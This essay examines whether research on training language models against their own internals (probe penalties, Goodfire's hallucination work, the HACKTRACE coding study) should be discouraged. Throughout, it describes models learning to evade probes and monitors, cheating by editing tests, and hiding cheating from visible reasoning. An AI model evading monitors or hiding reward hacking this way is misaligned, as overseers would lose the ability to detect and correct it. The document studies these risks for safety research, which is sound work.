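# Should research on risky-seeming AI methods be discouraged because of how it might be used in products?

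## What does it mean to discourage research because of how it may be used?

In February 2026 Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that developers use a model's internals to steer its training. Critics objected the next day. Satya Benson, in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), called the plan an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools people use to check it. Others defended the research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that he did not know whether anyone should use such methods on the most capable models, but that failing to find out would be a clear mistake.

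The worry is mostly about what happens after the experiment, when a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) adopts the method. Nanda's best guess is that people who oppose the research itself hold two beliefs: that the method would probably do harm if labs used it, and that studying it makes labs likely enough to use it. They need both beliefs, because there is no reason to stop an experiment on a terrible method that no lab will ever adopt, or on one that every lab adopts and that works fine. The second belief also includes a causal claim, that labs would adopt the method because of the research and not because they would have worked it out anyway.

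### The machine learning, in one example

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. In McGrath's example, a model is trained on texts in which someone does basic maths while talking like a pirate. The model predicts the next word from part of a text, and a formula called the loss expresses the error as a single number, which is low if the model gave the real next word a high probability. Gradient descent then calculates which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After many such texts, the model is better at maths and also talks like a pirate, because both lowered the loss.

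In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer to 7 + 5 instead of imitating text. A rule or judge gives the answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the rule checks only the sum, "Arr, that be 12" gets the same reward as "12".

To produce either answer, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which are the internals the dispute is about. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in them that a person can name. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many such patterns, to break down what the model would learn from one piece of pirate maths. For each pattern, the researchers measured how strongly the training update pushed along it, weighted that by how active the pattern was, and averaged over the text. They found patterns for maths and pirate talk, along with some stray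 patterns, including encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So".

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that uses the activations to detect whether one concept or behaviour is present. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and converts the total into a score *p* between 0 and 1. Here *p* would be the estimated probability that the model is in pirate mode.

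Training on internals means using such readings in any way to shape what the model learns, and Nanda lists several ways to do it. A developer can add the probe's score to the loss, so that gradient descent minimises loss + λ*p*, where λ sets how much the score counts. Gradient descent then has exact directions for lowering the score, some of which may fool the probe. Or the developer can put the score into the reward, which becomes *r* − λ*p*, and the model learns only from the total. Suppose a correct sum earns 1, λ is 0.5, and the probe scores the pirate answer at 0.9 and the plain one at 0.1. The pirate answer earns 0.55 and the plain one 0.95, so training pushes the model towards plain speech. Developers can also change the activations directly during training, by adding or deleting a pattern that represents a concept.

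A model can lower *p* in two ways. It can stop talking like a pirate, or it can keep doing so and represent the pirate talk in activations that the probe does not read. This hardly matters for pirate talk, because anyone can see it in the answer. But if the behavior is lying, the probe may have been the best way to detect it. This is why the critics want to keep interpretability out of training and use it as a held-out test, so that passing it is evidence about the model.

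### From idea to product

A method passes through roughly six steps on its way from somebody's head to a product, and different people can stop it at each.

| Step | What exists by then | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A plan, perhaps an essay | The researcher, or whoever pays for the researcher's time |
| Small experiment | A test model and some measurements | The researcher, the employer, the funder; an ethics board if people take part |
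| Paper or code | Instructions that others can follow | The authors and their employer; a conference can refuse only its own platform |
| Frontier training run | A new top model that the method has shaped | The lab's managers and engineers; a government, if its law covers training |
| Internal deployment | The model at work inside the lab, before or without public release | The lab, and a government if its law reaches inside the company |
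| Public release | A product | The lab, regulators and, weakly, customers |

Productisation is the step at which a method becomes part of a system that companies sell or many people use, so it belongs in the lower half of the table. Real projects don't follow the table neatly. McGrath's essay of 5 February already reported results from a small experiment that used a probe as a source of reward, and the method was at the third step by 11 February, when Goodfire published the paper on it, *Features as Rewards*.

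In the upper rows, thousands of researchers each decide for themselves, so one refusal stops only one project, and somebody else can start it again. From the fourth row on, a handful of companies decide, so one refusal matters a great deal. Someone replying under Nanda's essay estimated that a method like Goodfire's has about five possible buyers. The third step also can't be reversed, since nobody can recall a paper that people have read.

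Most of the disagreement over discouraging research is about which row the gate belongs in. McGrath put it at the fourth row, writing that solutions to the held-out-test problem would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run. People who would rather see no such research want the gate two or three rows higher.

The answer depends on the kind of harm. Research risk is harm from doing the research itself, such as underpaying participants, scraping private data, or letting an experimental agent loose on other people's computers. Publication risk is harm from others learning the result, as when a paper describes an unpatched security hole. Deployment risk is harm from a system that uses the method and acts in the world. This includes internal deployment, because a model at work inside a company can already do damage. A frontier training run is hard to classify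 as research or deployment, because the lab considers it research but it may involve a very capable system with access to real tools.

The code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, lists harms from the research process (pay, consent, privacy, copyright) separately from harmful consequences. The list of consequences mixes those of publication with those of deployment. This is understandable, since one often leads to the other, but it makes it easy to respond to a worry about deployment by restricting publication without asking whether the restriction would help.

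### Two feared users

Discouraging research because of how it may be used would sometimes help. *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, from ACL Rolling Review, a system for reviewing papers on language technology, includes a sample review of a project whose method would "out" LGBTQIA people, some of them falsely, if somebody applied it. The sample reviewer asks how the authors got permission to scrape and reshare their data, which concerns the risks of doing the research. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm of outing people and says the best the authors can do is promise not to release the model, data or code.

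The feared user in that case is an outsider, such as a harasser, a criminal or perhaps a hostile government. Many outsiders could run the finished code but far fewer could rebuild it, so withholding it provides real protection. Milder options include structured access, which lets approved people use a model, dataset or method under conditions without handing it over, and staged release, which puts it out in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. The NeurIPS code calls for similar controls where a model carries a high risk of misuse, and suggests that users agree to a code of conduct before they get access.

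In the Goodfire dispute, the feared user is a frontier lab that means no harm. The worry is that the lab will adopt a method because it makes a better product, and in doing so wreck the checks that it and everyone else rely on. Structured access is close to useless here, since a frontier lab would be among the first users approved. Secrecy is not much better if the lab can redo the work, and a commenter on Nanda's essay expects that a sufficiently motivated lab could. Evidence that the method backfires might change a lab's behaviour, and so might a binding rule about training and release.

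One of Nanda's critics in the same discussion expects labs to use any method that helps with capabilities or deployment unless somebody has shown that it teaches models to hide bad behaviour. The critic calls this an inverted burden of proof, and it probably is. But if labs do behave like that, a published experiment showing the damage is one of the few things that would stop them, so the critic's point is also a reason to do the research.

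### Ways to discourage research, from weak to strong

Criticism is the mildest form of discouragement because it binds nobody, though it can be very blunt. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), quotes two warnings against training on interpretability, from Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022 and Zvi Mowshowitz in 2025. Mowshowitz's rule is to train on a model's final output and never on its method or on the tools for reading that method. Byrnes calls the argument entirely right, but he defends research on a brain-inspired design that he thinks escapes the obvious form of the problem. A person can therefore condemn the straightforward use of a method and still want people to study related ones. Despite such warnings, *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post of March 2026, argues that the most promising way to align these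 systems will look like training on interpretability, though it concedes that this is dangerous territory.

Loss of funding or standing has a stronger effect and is difficult to see, because nobody issues a ruling. A doctoral student hears that a topic is disreputable and picks another one. A commenter on Nanda's essay worries that untested assumptions could create this kind of taboo on promising work. The pressure also affects some researchers more than others. Goodfire, which announced a new round of investment on the day McGrath's essay came out, can probably live with some disapproval, but a student who depends on one funder cannot.

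Researchers can also choose to do the work but share it only with people they trust. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines interpretability findings that contributed to work on more capable models. The author doubted that this particular work would speed AI up much, but still considered such spillovers a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, and recommended less risky ways of sharing it. This form of restraint stops the third step but not the second.

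Conference rules are weaker than they sound. NeurIPS has asked authors to consider ethics and broader impact since 2021 and adopted its code in April 2023. The code rules out research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also "strongly" discourages any work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy or free speech, whatever the authors intended. In most of the rest, NeurIPS asks authors to think about consequences and report them. Nothing in the code would plainly bar a paper on training against a probe. Enforcement is also light. Under the 2026 procedure that NeurIPS (2026) describes, ethics reviewers mainly see papers that the programme committee has flagged, and they only advise the committee, which makes the final decision alone. The journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) expects authors to discuss harmful consequences "while avoiding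 excessive speculation". A harm that depends on some lab's choice three steps later could easily count as excessive speculation. Authors whose paper is rejected can still put it online.

Law is the strongest form of discouragement, and the fullest proposal for it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far outstrips people at every mental task. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also ban research that advances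 towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents, and note that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

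Scher and colleagues include the ban in their plan even though they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They include it because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, which would put it below the threshold for monitoring. A single invention can also speed up this trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Their case for restricting research therefore rests mostly on the claim that a limit on training would not hold by itself.

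## Is it dangerous to use a model's internals to train it?

It can be. The two sides of the Goodfire dispute largely agree on which method is most dangerous, but they disagree about the gentler methods and about how a developer could check a model after using the checking tools to train it.

### Four variants

Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* adds a fourth method to the three already described (putting a probe's score in the loss, putting it in the reward, and changing the activations directly). The fourth combines any of these with regular retraining of the probe, so that the probe keeps up with the model's changing activations.

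Nanda worries more about using the probe in the loss than in the reward, because only the loss sends gradients through it, though he thinks the probe could break in either case. McGrath's company, which critics accuse of using the forbidden technique, rejects this most literal version of it. On The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath called running gradients through the probe an "extremely bad idea" and said that researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research group, had tried it and seen it fail at once.

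One commenter on Nanda's essay guessed instead that the reward version is worse, because gradients through one probe would probably disable only that probe, while the damage from reward might spread to others. Another commenter pointed out that labs have long trained on something similar. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers, often amounts to a simple probe on the last layer of a network, and this doesn't seem to have done terrible harm to interpretability. That is a little reassuring, but the probe is usually on a separate network, not the one being trained.

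Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe during training, for example every 100 steps. Training against a fixed probe pushes the model to evade only that probe, and researchers can probably fit a new one to the finished model. If the developer keeps replacing the probe, training pushes the model to become unreadable by any probe. But Nanda also expects retraining to make the technique more effective, so a developer who cares mainly about results has a reason to do it.

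A commenter objected that the risk doesn't obviously grow with each replacement, because if a new probe could read the model after the first round, a new probe can probably read it after the second. Nanda answered that enough rounds would eventually break probing altogether. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review posted in July 2026, reports that periodic retraining made little difference to how often models came out honest in the experiments in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026). But Nanda worries about whether anyone can still read the model as well as whether it is honest.

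Nanda also thinks the purpose matters. He sees little harm in using internals to make a model write tidier code or adapt better to a user's language and culture. He is more nervous about using them to make a model safe, which is the use safety researchers want most. Training away reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), for example, might damage the tools for detecting deception in general.

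### The case for a held-out test

Yudkowsky warned in 2022, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that penalising thoughts a detector flags as bad trains a model partly to have better thoughts and partly to have thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

Mowshowitz's rule of March 2025 rests on the same fear, that a developer who trains on a technique for reading the model will soon lose that technique where it matters most. He calls the information from such a technique precious and wants developers to save it for checking the model.

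Both versions rest on the claim that a model may learn to hide what a monitor looks for. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI and concerns written reasoning, not activations. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning showed a plan to cheat, and cheating fell at first but then returned without showing in the reasoning.

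One of Nanda's commenters gave the clearest reason to be more protective of a model's internals than of anything else a developer could train on. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations behind it. A developer who trains on the activations has nothing left to check, so if the bad behaviour disappears from view, nobody can tell whether it has stopped.

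Nanda replied that "internals" covers many different tools. If simple probes for one concept break, more complex probes or probes for other concepts may still work. He also doubts that the held-out test is as useful as its defenders assume. In February 2026 he knew of no lie detector he trusted, and he thought Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports was experimental and that no important conclusion depended on it.

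A lab has less to lose by training on a test if the test is poor at catching unsafe models. Suppose ordinary training produces a safe model 50% of the time, an unsafe model that the test catches 40% of the time, and an unsafe model that the test misses 10% of the time. A lab that discards every model it catches and starts again ends up with an unsafe one with probability 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 17%. To do better, training on internals would have to produce unsafe models less than 17% of the time, and the lab could no longer rely on the test to check whether it had succeeded. If the test instead caught an unsafe model 10% of the time and missed one 40% of the time, training on internals would only have to produce unsafe models less than 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%, of the time.

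The calculation is too favorable to the held-out test in one respect, because it assumes the lab starts again when a model fails. A lab that instead tweaks the failed model until it passes is also training against the test, slowly and by hand.

### Goodfire's three replies

The first reply is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained writes an answer, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations. Changes inside the model being trained can't affect the score unless they change what it writes. The score goes into the reward, not the loss. McGrath concedes that naive training against a probe ruins the probe, but says this fairly simple change kept working over billions of tokens (word fragments) of reinforcement learning.

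The second reply is a principle McGrath calls "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation that determines how gradient descent changes each weight. In his pirate example, cutting the pirate part out of every training update fails because all the texts are in pirate talk and the model learns it anyway. He would rather change the training so that the wanted behaviour is also the easy one to learn.

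His favourite example is inoculation prompting, which doesn't use the model's internals. Developers who expect a model to find loopholes in its training tasks tell it in advance that using them is fine. The model still gets the same reward for using a loophole, but it is now following its instructions when it does, so training doesn't teach it to be the kind of model that ignores them.

In the third reply, which addresses the held-out test directly, McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. This is practical because a training tool has to run constantly and must use little compute, while a test before release happens once and can be slow and use much more. Developers could use sparse autoencoders, the pattern-finding tools from the pirate example, in training and keep activation oracles for the test. Activation oracles are language models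 that answer questions about another model's activations.

McGrath admits a weakness in this plan. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, and if every tool depends on some assumption of this kind, the two sets can differ only so much. A model whose activations no longer fit the assumption could make both sets fail at once. He therefore puts more hope in flexible tools such as activation oracles, which assume less. He also says that every proposed solution, including his own, is still hypothetical.

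### Goodfire's test on hallucinations

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied the frozen-copy method to hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with about 12 billion weights, using roughly 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, marked which claims in Gemma's answers were false. The researchers then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

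The finished system has two pairs of probes. The first pair finds each factual claim in an answer and estimates the probability that it is false. When the estimate is high, the system prompts the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The second pair reads the frozen copy and scores the retraction or correction. The original model then reads the text and scores it for legibility and relevance. The reward is the product of all three scores, so gibberish gets very little reward even if a probe scores it highly.

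Saving money was a large part of the motivation for using probes. Prasad and colleagues estimate that paying Gemini to check claims during the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000. Checking them with probes cost about $3,800.

The result was 58% fewer hallucinations. Ten of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from retractions and corrections that fixed a false claim. The other 35 came from inserting these corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. To get the full 58%, the probes have to keep running while people use the model, and the system has to draft each correction 32 times and pick the best. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but without the training, the original model had roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, so training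 on internals accounts for perhaps half of the 58% reduction.

The first pair of probes still worked after training, as Prasad and colleagues expected, because training never optimized against them. The second pair was a harder test because it supplied the reward. These probes picked out good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, although the researchers checked this on only one training run. The model also hadn't become evasive in the ordinary sense, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely moved, and the largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

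This is good evidence that training on internals doesn't always ruin the probe, but weaker evidence about frontier models. The paper acknowledges that the probe might fail under further optimisation, which the experiment couldn't easily test. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that with too much training the model became incoherent before anything subverted the probe, so Goodfire stopped. Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final evaluation, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could go unnoticed, though the researchers did audit its work by hand.

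The experiment also had an advantage that a frontier lab might lack, because Gemini with web search could check whether Gemma's claims were true. A lab training the most capable model in existence couldn't use a web search to find out whether that model means what it says.

### Deleting a concept, or adding it

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, trains a model on new data while deleting the patterns that represent an unwanted concept directly from its activations. Nanda, who worked on it, expects training on internals to help most with problems of this kind, where the same data could teach a good lesson or a bad one.

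Emergent misalignment is one example. Researchers trained models on bad code or bad medical advice and found that the models became malicious in general. But the data also fits a narrower lesson, since a model can write bad code without being malicious about everything else. According to Nanda, gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. The deletion therefore only has to make the broad lesson harder to learn than the narrow one, which is much easier than withstanding every attempt to get around it. He said of the results that this "seems to somewhat work."

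In the pirate example, the method would stop working if every text were in pirate talk. No other lesson would fit the data equally well, so training would keep pushing the model to relearn what was deleted.

Preventative steering, from Anthropic's 2025 persona vectors paper, does the reverse and adds the unwanted trait during training. On The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, compared it to inoculation prompting. If the developer has already supplied the trait, the data does less to push the model toward learning it. The developer then stops adding the trait before people use the model.

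Neither method rewards a model for scoring low on a detector, so the held-out-test objection applies to them less directly. They could still change how a model represents the trait, so a lab would want to know whether its other tools can find the trait afterwards. Both methods also need someone to identify the right concept in advance. That is easier in an experiment built around one known fault than in a frontier training run, where the model learns many things at once and researchers may not yet have identified the worst of them. McGrath, who counts both methods among Goodfire's inspirations, says that present techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours and that researchers still need to learn how their effectiveness changes as models grow.

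### Byrnes's exception

Byrnes accepts these warnings about language models, unless interpretability becomes so good that no bad thoughts could go undetected, which he considers unlikely.

Byrnes starts his case for the brain-inspired design with compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see the friend. He infers that some part of the brain reads a person's beliefs and produces a reward or penalty based on them. In his terms, the brain already does a form of training on internals, and we can still recognize that our friends are unhappy.

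Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. Beliefs improve by predicting what will happen. Desires are a learned score, built on top of beliefs, of how good or bad a thought or plan is. The compassion mechanism reads the beliefs and changes the reward, which then changes the desires. The reward doesn't directly change the beliefs, so no gradient pushes them to become unreadable. As Byrnes puts it, "the loop doesn't close." A language model has no such separation, because the same training signal can change everything in it.

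On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction. If the system already has a deceptive plan that the detector misses, and tries it by chance, it will tend to repeat the plan because there is no penalty. The reward might even lead the system towards such a plan gradually, if a partial version brings a little reward. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the language-model case, since the reward can't directly create a new deceptive plan among the system's beliefs.

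He doesn't claim that the brain's version works especially well. Human social instincts are less reliably kind than they seem in theory, and he says the whole approach might be unworkable. It would also need an AI with a boundary between beliefs and desires, which nobody has shown how to build. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which restricts which weights a given training signal can change, but noted that a language model may have no weights that hold only desires.

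### Cheating in code, with strong and weak penalties

The question is still most pressing for language models, and newer experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the details of the penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models against deception probes on coding tasks where cheating arises naturally. Depending on the settings, the models became either honest or evasive.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model had to write programs that passed a set of tests, with instructions to succeed "by any means necessary". In some versions of the task, it could edit the tests. The reward was *r* − λ*p*, as in the pirate example. Here *r* was 1 point for passing the visible tests, and *p* was a probe's cheating score.

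The researchers compared two probes. Their own reads activations that the model computes anyway while writing the code. The other, a self-report probe, feeds the finished code back into the model with a question about whether it answered truthfully, and reads the activations then. The figures below come from one of their training set-ups, measured on problems the model hadn't trained on.

| Penalty weight λ | Cheating share of passing solutions, HACKTRACE probe | Cheating share, self-report probe | Honest passes per attempt, HACKTRACE probe | Honest passes, self-report probe |
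|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

The pattern follows from the rewards. An honest attempt that fails gets a reward of about 0. If λ is 0.5, a successful cheat gets at least 0.5 even when the probe is certain it is a cheat, so cheating is still better rewarded than failing honestly. If λ is 10, a cheat the probe is certain about gets −9. A developer who cautiously applied a small penalty with the HACKTRACE probe would have gained almost nothing from it.

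"Honest" here means that the model passed the visible tests without cheating, but many of those solutions were still wrong. With strong penalties, 16–17% of attempts were honest and also passed a second set of tests that the model never saw, compared with 3–6% under ordinary training. This improvement is less dramatic than the fall in cheating.

Short training runs can hide differences between probes. At a λ of 1, the probe from Jiang and colleagues and the self-report probe looked roughly comparable after 120 steps. When Jiang and colleagues continued the training to 360 steps, cheating fell to zero with their probe but was 51% with the self-report probe.

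Their most useful result for the held-out-test question comes from a separate experiment, in which they penalised the model with a detector that looks only at the words in the code. The penalty failed. At the start, the detector had a 96% chance of scoring a random cheating solution above a random honest one. By step 240 the chance had fallen to 14%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and cheating had returned to 46% of the passing solutions in training. Mowshowitz's warning had come true for that detector. But the HACKTRACE probe, which they hadn't used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

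So losing one detector didn't mean losing all of them. But the two that Jiang and colleagues compared were very different, because one read text and the other read activations. The result doesn't show that two probes reading the same activations would fail separately, which is closer to what a lab would need if it both trained and tested on internals. The experiment also involved only one small model and a few hundred steps, and nobody tried to attack the probe.

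### How different do the tools have to be?

The July review, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, proposes a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. It would let developers train on any measure of good behaviour, including one based on internals, as long as they keep other measures that aren't correlated with it out of training. Measures can be correlated because one stops working when the other does, or because both miss the same problems. The post acknowledges that this correlation is hard to measure, and its author's group, Aether, is still working on it.

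The review also suggests why some experiments go well and others badly. In a study by Gupta and Jenner, models learned to evade probes, but the researchers had rewarded them for the behaviour the probes detected, so the models could not earn reward by being honest. In Goodfire's experiment the honest option was easy, since a model can state what it knows and admit ignorance about the rest. This explanation fits Nanda's path of least resistance and Goodfire's principle about backprop, and it suggests that we should expect trouble on tasks that a model can't do well without cheating or deceiving someone.

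Even an imperfect probe can help. The review describes an experiment by ariaw and colleagues in which a penalty from a probe that was only about 80% accurate eliminated cheating in every run, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

In the hallucination and coding experiments, researchers had an outside way to check answers, such as a web search or a hidden set of tests. No comparable check exists for deception about a model's own aims, and Goodfire's founders don't claim to have solved this problem. Balsam said on The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive at the current level of understanding, and that there may be some purposes they should never be used for. McGrath would want serious auditing exercises before anyone used the techniques in a frontier training run, to show that people could still find a model's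 faults at least as well as they could without the training.

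## If a method would be harmful in use, is that a reason not to study it?

A method's harmfulness in use is a reason not to study it only if studying it makes that use more likely. The critics' argument, as Nanda reconstructs it in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, requires both that the method would probably do harm if frontier labs used it and that research makes the labs likely enough to use it.

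Even together, the two premises leave out what the research might find. Research can encourage adoption by making a method better known and easier to use. But an experiment can also show that the method is harmful, and a lab that reads about it may drop a plan to use it.

### What the answer is worth

The value of information is the average result of deciding with it, minus the average result of deciding without it. Suppose a careful lab is considering a method that is equally likely to be harmful or safe. Adopting a harmful method loses the lab 100, and adopting a safe one gains it 60. Without knowing which kind it has, the lab would lose 20 on average by adopting the method, so it doesn't adopt it and gets 0. If a free experiment reveals which kind it is, the lab adopts the method only when it is safe and gains 30 on average, so the information is worth 30.

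In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with proving that free information never has a negative expected value for someone who correctly updates their beliefs on it. Graves extends the proof to uncertain information, which is closer to what a small experiment provides.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false. They would replace the advice "look before you leap" with "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and they think looking is rational only when it is a way to do that.

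AI researchers often test methods without deciding whether a lab will use them. If the lab would make the same decision whatever the experiment found, the information has no value, and the research may still do harm by drawing attention to the method.

### When research does more good than harm

The argument needs six quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the method is harmful.
- *H* is the harm if labs adopt a harmful method.
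- *B* is the benefit if they adopt a safe one.
- *a*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that labs adopt the method without the research.
- *a*<sub>H</sub> is the chance that they adopt it after the research if it is harmful.
- *a*<sub>S</sub> is the chance that they adopt it after the research if it is safe.

Without research, labs can't tell a harmful method from a safe one, so they adopt either with the same chance. The average outcome is *a*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *q*)*B* − *a*<sub>0</sub>*qH*. With research, it is *a*<sub>S</sub>(1 − *q*)*B* − *a*<sub>H</sub>*qH*. The second is better than the first when

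*qH*(*a*<sub>H</sub> − *a*<sub>0</sub>) < (1 − *q*)*B*(*a*<sub>S</sub> − *a*<sub>0</sub>).

The left side is the harm from any extra adoption of a harmful method that the research causes, and the right side is the benefit from any extra adoption of a safe one. If the research makes labs less likely to adopt a harmful method, the left side is negative, which counts in favour of the research.

Nobody has measured these quantities for training on internals, so the numbers below are invented. Let *q* be 0.5, *H* 100, *B* 60, *a*<sub>0</sub> 0.2 and *a*<sub>S</sub> 0.5. The condition becomes 50(*a*<sub>H</sub> − 0.2) < 9, so research helps only if *a*<sub>H</sub> is below 0.38. The table compares labs that heed the results with labs that ignore them.

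| | No research | Research, and labs heed it | Research, and labs ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption if harmful | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of adoption if safe | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of adoption | 20% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Average outcome | −4 | +12.5 | −10 |

Research improves the outcome by 16.5 if labs heed it and worsens it by 6 if they don't.

When labs heed the research, both of the critics' premises are true as loosely stated. The method does more harm than good on average, and the research makes labs more likely to adopt it. But the research still helps, because it makes labs more likely to adopt the method only when it is safe. The critics therefore need a stronger second premise, that research makes labs more likely to adopt the method *when it is harmful*, and by enough to outweigh the benefit.

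Someone who fears human extinction will think 100 is far too small for *H*. If *H* is 1,000, the cut-off for *a*<sub>H</sub> falls from 0.38 to about 0.22, so research can increase the adoption of harmful methods only slightly before it does net damage. But the gain when labs heed the research also rises, from 16.5 to 84, while the loss when they ignore it rises from 6 to 141. A larger *H* makes it more important to know how labs respond to evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the research should happen.

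Labs can also be misled when they follow all the evidence, because an experiment on a small model might miss a harm that only appears in a large one. Suppose labs adopt a method 5% of the time after a warning and 50% of the time after an all-clear, and that experiments never raise a false alarm. If the experiments catch 80% of harmful methods, *a*<sub>H</sub> is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.14, and the research is clearly worth doing. If they catch fewer than about 27%, *a*<sub>H</sub> rises above 0.38 and the research does net harm. This is a serious worry for research on deception about a model's own aims, where no outside check exists.

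### Repairs, and other people's research

Research on a method that would be harmful in use can also find ways to fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) mostly concerns deliberate attackers, but an appendix discusses people who cause harm through negligence or because they put other goals first. It suggests asking whether publication makes these people more likely to use a technology harmfully, given what they can understand and apply and what knowledge they would have had anyway. When the harm is unintended, the appendix says, fixing the technology itself is likely to be a key part of the solution.

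Even a modest chance of a repair can change the answer. Labs that ignore warnings might still use a repaired version of a method if it works just as well. If we assume they use every available repair and keep the same invented numbers, the research is worth doing when it repairs more than 15% of harmful methods. That assumption is optimistic, because some repairs make a model slower, more expensive or less capable, and a lab that ignores warnings might ignore those repairs too.

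Researchers often defend risky work by saying that someone else will do it if they don't. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) corrects this to "others might do it with a certain likelihood". That likelihood determines how much one researcher's choice matters. If there is a 75% chance that another group would run the experiment anyway, one researcher's refusal prevents only a quarter of the expected effect. The loss of 6 becomes 1.5, and the gain of 16.5 becomes about 4.1. The argument can therefore reduce the loss from a study, but it can't turn that loss into a gain.

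*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* also argues that researchers who abstain set an example that others may copy. If so, the 75% isn't fixed, and refusing has a larger effect than it first appears. The paper considers attempts to restrict basic machine-learning research misguided, because the methods have countless uses.

### When the next decision-maker has different priorities

Climate economists have studied a similar problem in more detail for solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by putting sulphur into the stratosphere. It might work, or its side effects might make things worse. Quaas, Quaas and colleagues (2017), in *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management*, modelled whether to do the research to find out.

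In Quaas and colleagues' model, the first generation decides whether to do the research, the second decides how much to cut emissions, and the third decides whether to use the technology. They found that research makes deployment more likely, an effect they call the slippery slope. If the second generation learns that the technology is safe, it cuts emissions less, so the third is more likely to need the technology. But they conclude that the slippery slope is not in itself an argument against research. In their model, a generation that knows the technology is harmful never uses it.

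Even then, free and accurate research can make things worse from the first generation's point of view. In an invented example that uses their discount rates, full emission cuts cost 40 and prevent severe climate change, which is otherwise certain. Severe climate change does damage of 50 if the technology is safe, and 100 if the technology is harmful, because then nobody uses it. The two cases are equally likely.

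The second generation discounts harm to the third generation at 2% a year, so it counts harm 30 years away at about 55% of its size. Without research by the first generation, it expects average damage of 75, counts this as about 41, and so pays 40 for the cuts. If it knows the technology is safe, it expects damage of 50, counts this as about 28, and makes no cuts. If it knows the technology is harmful, it still makes the cuts.

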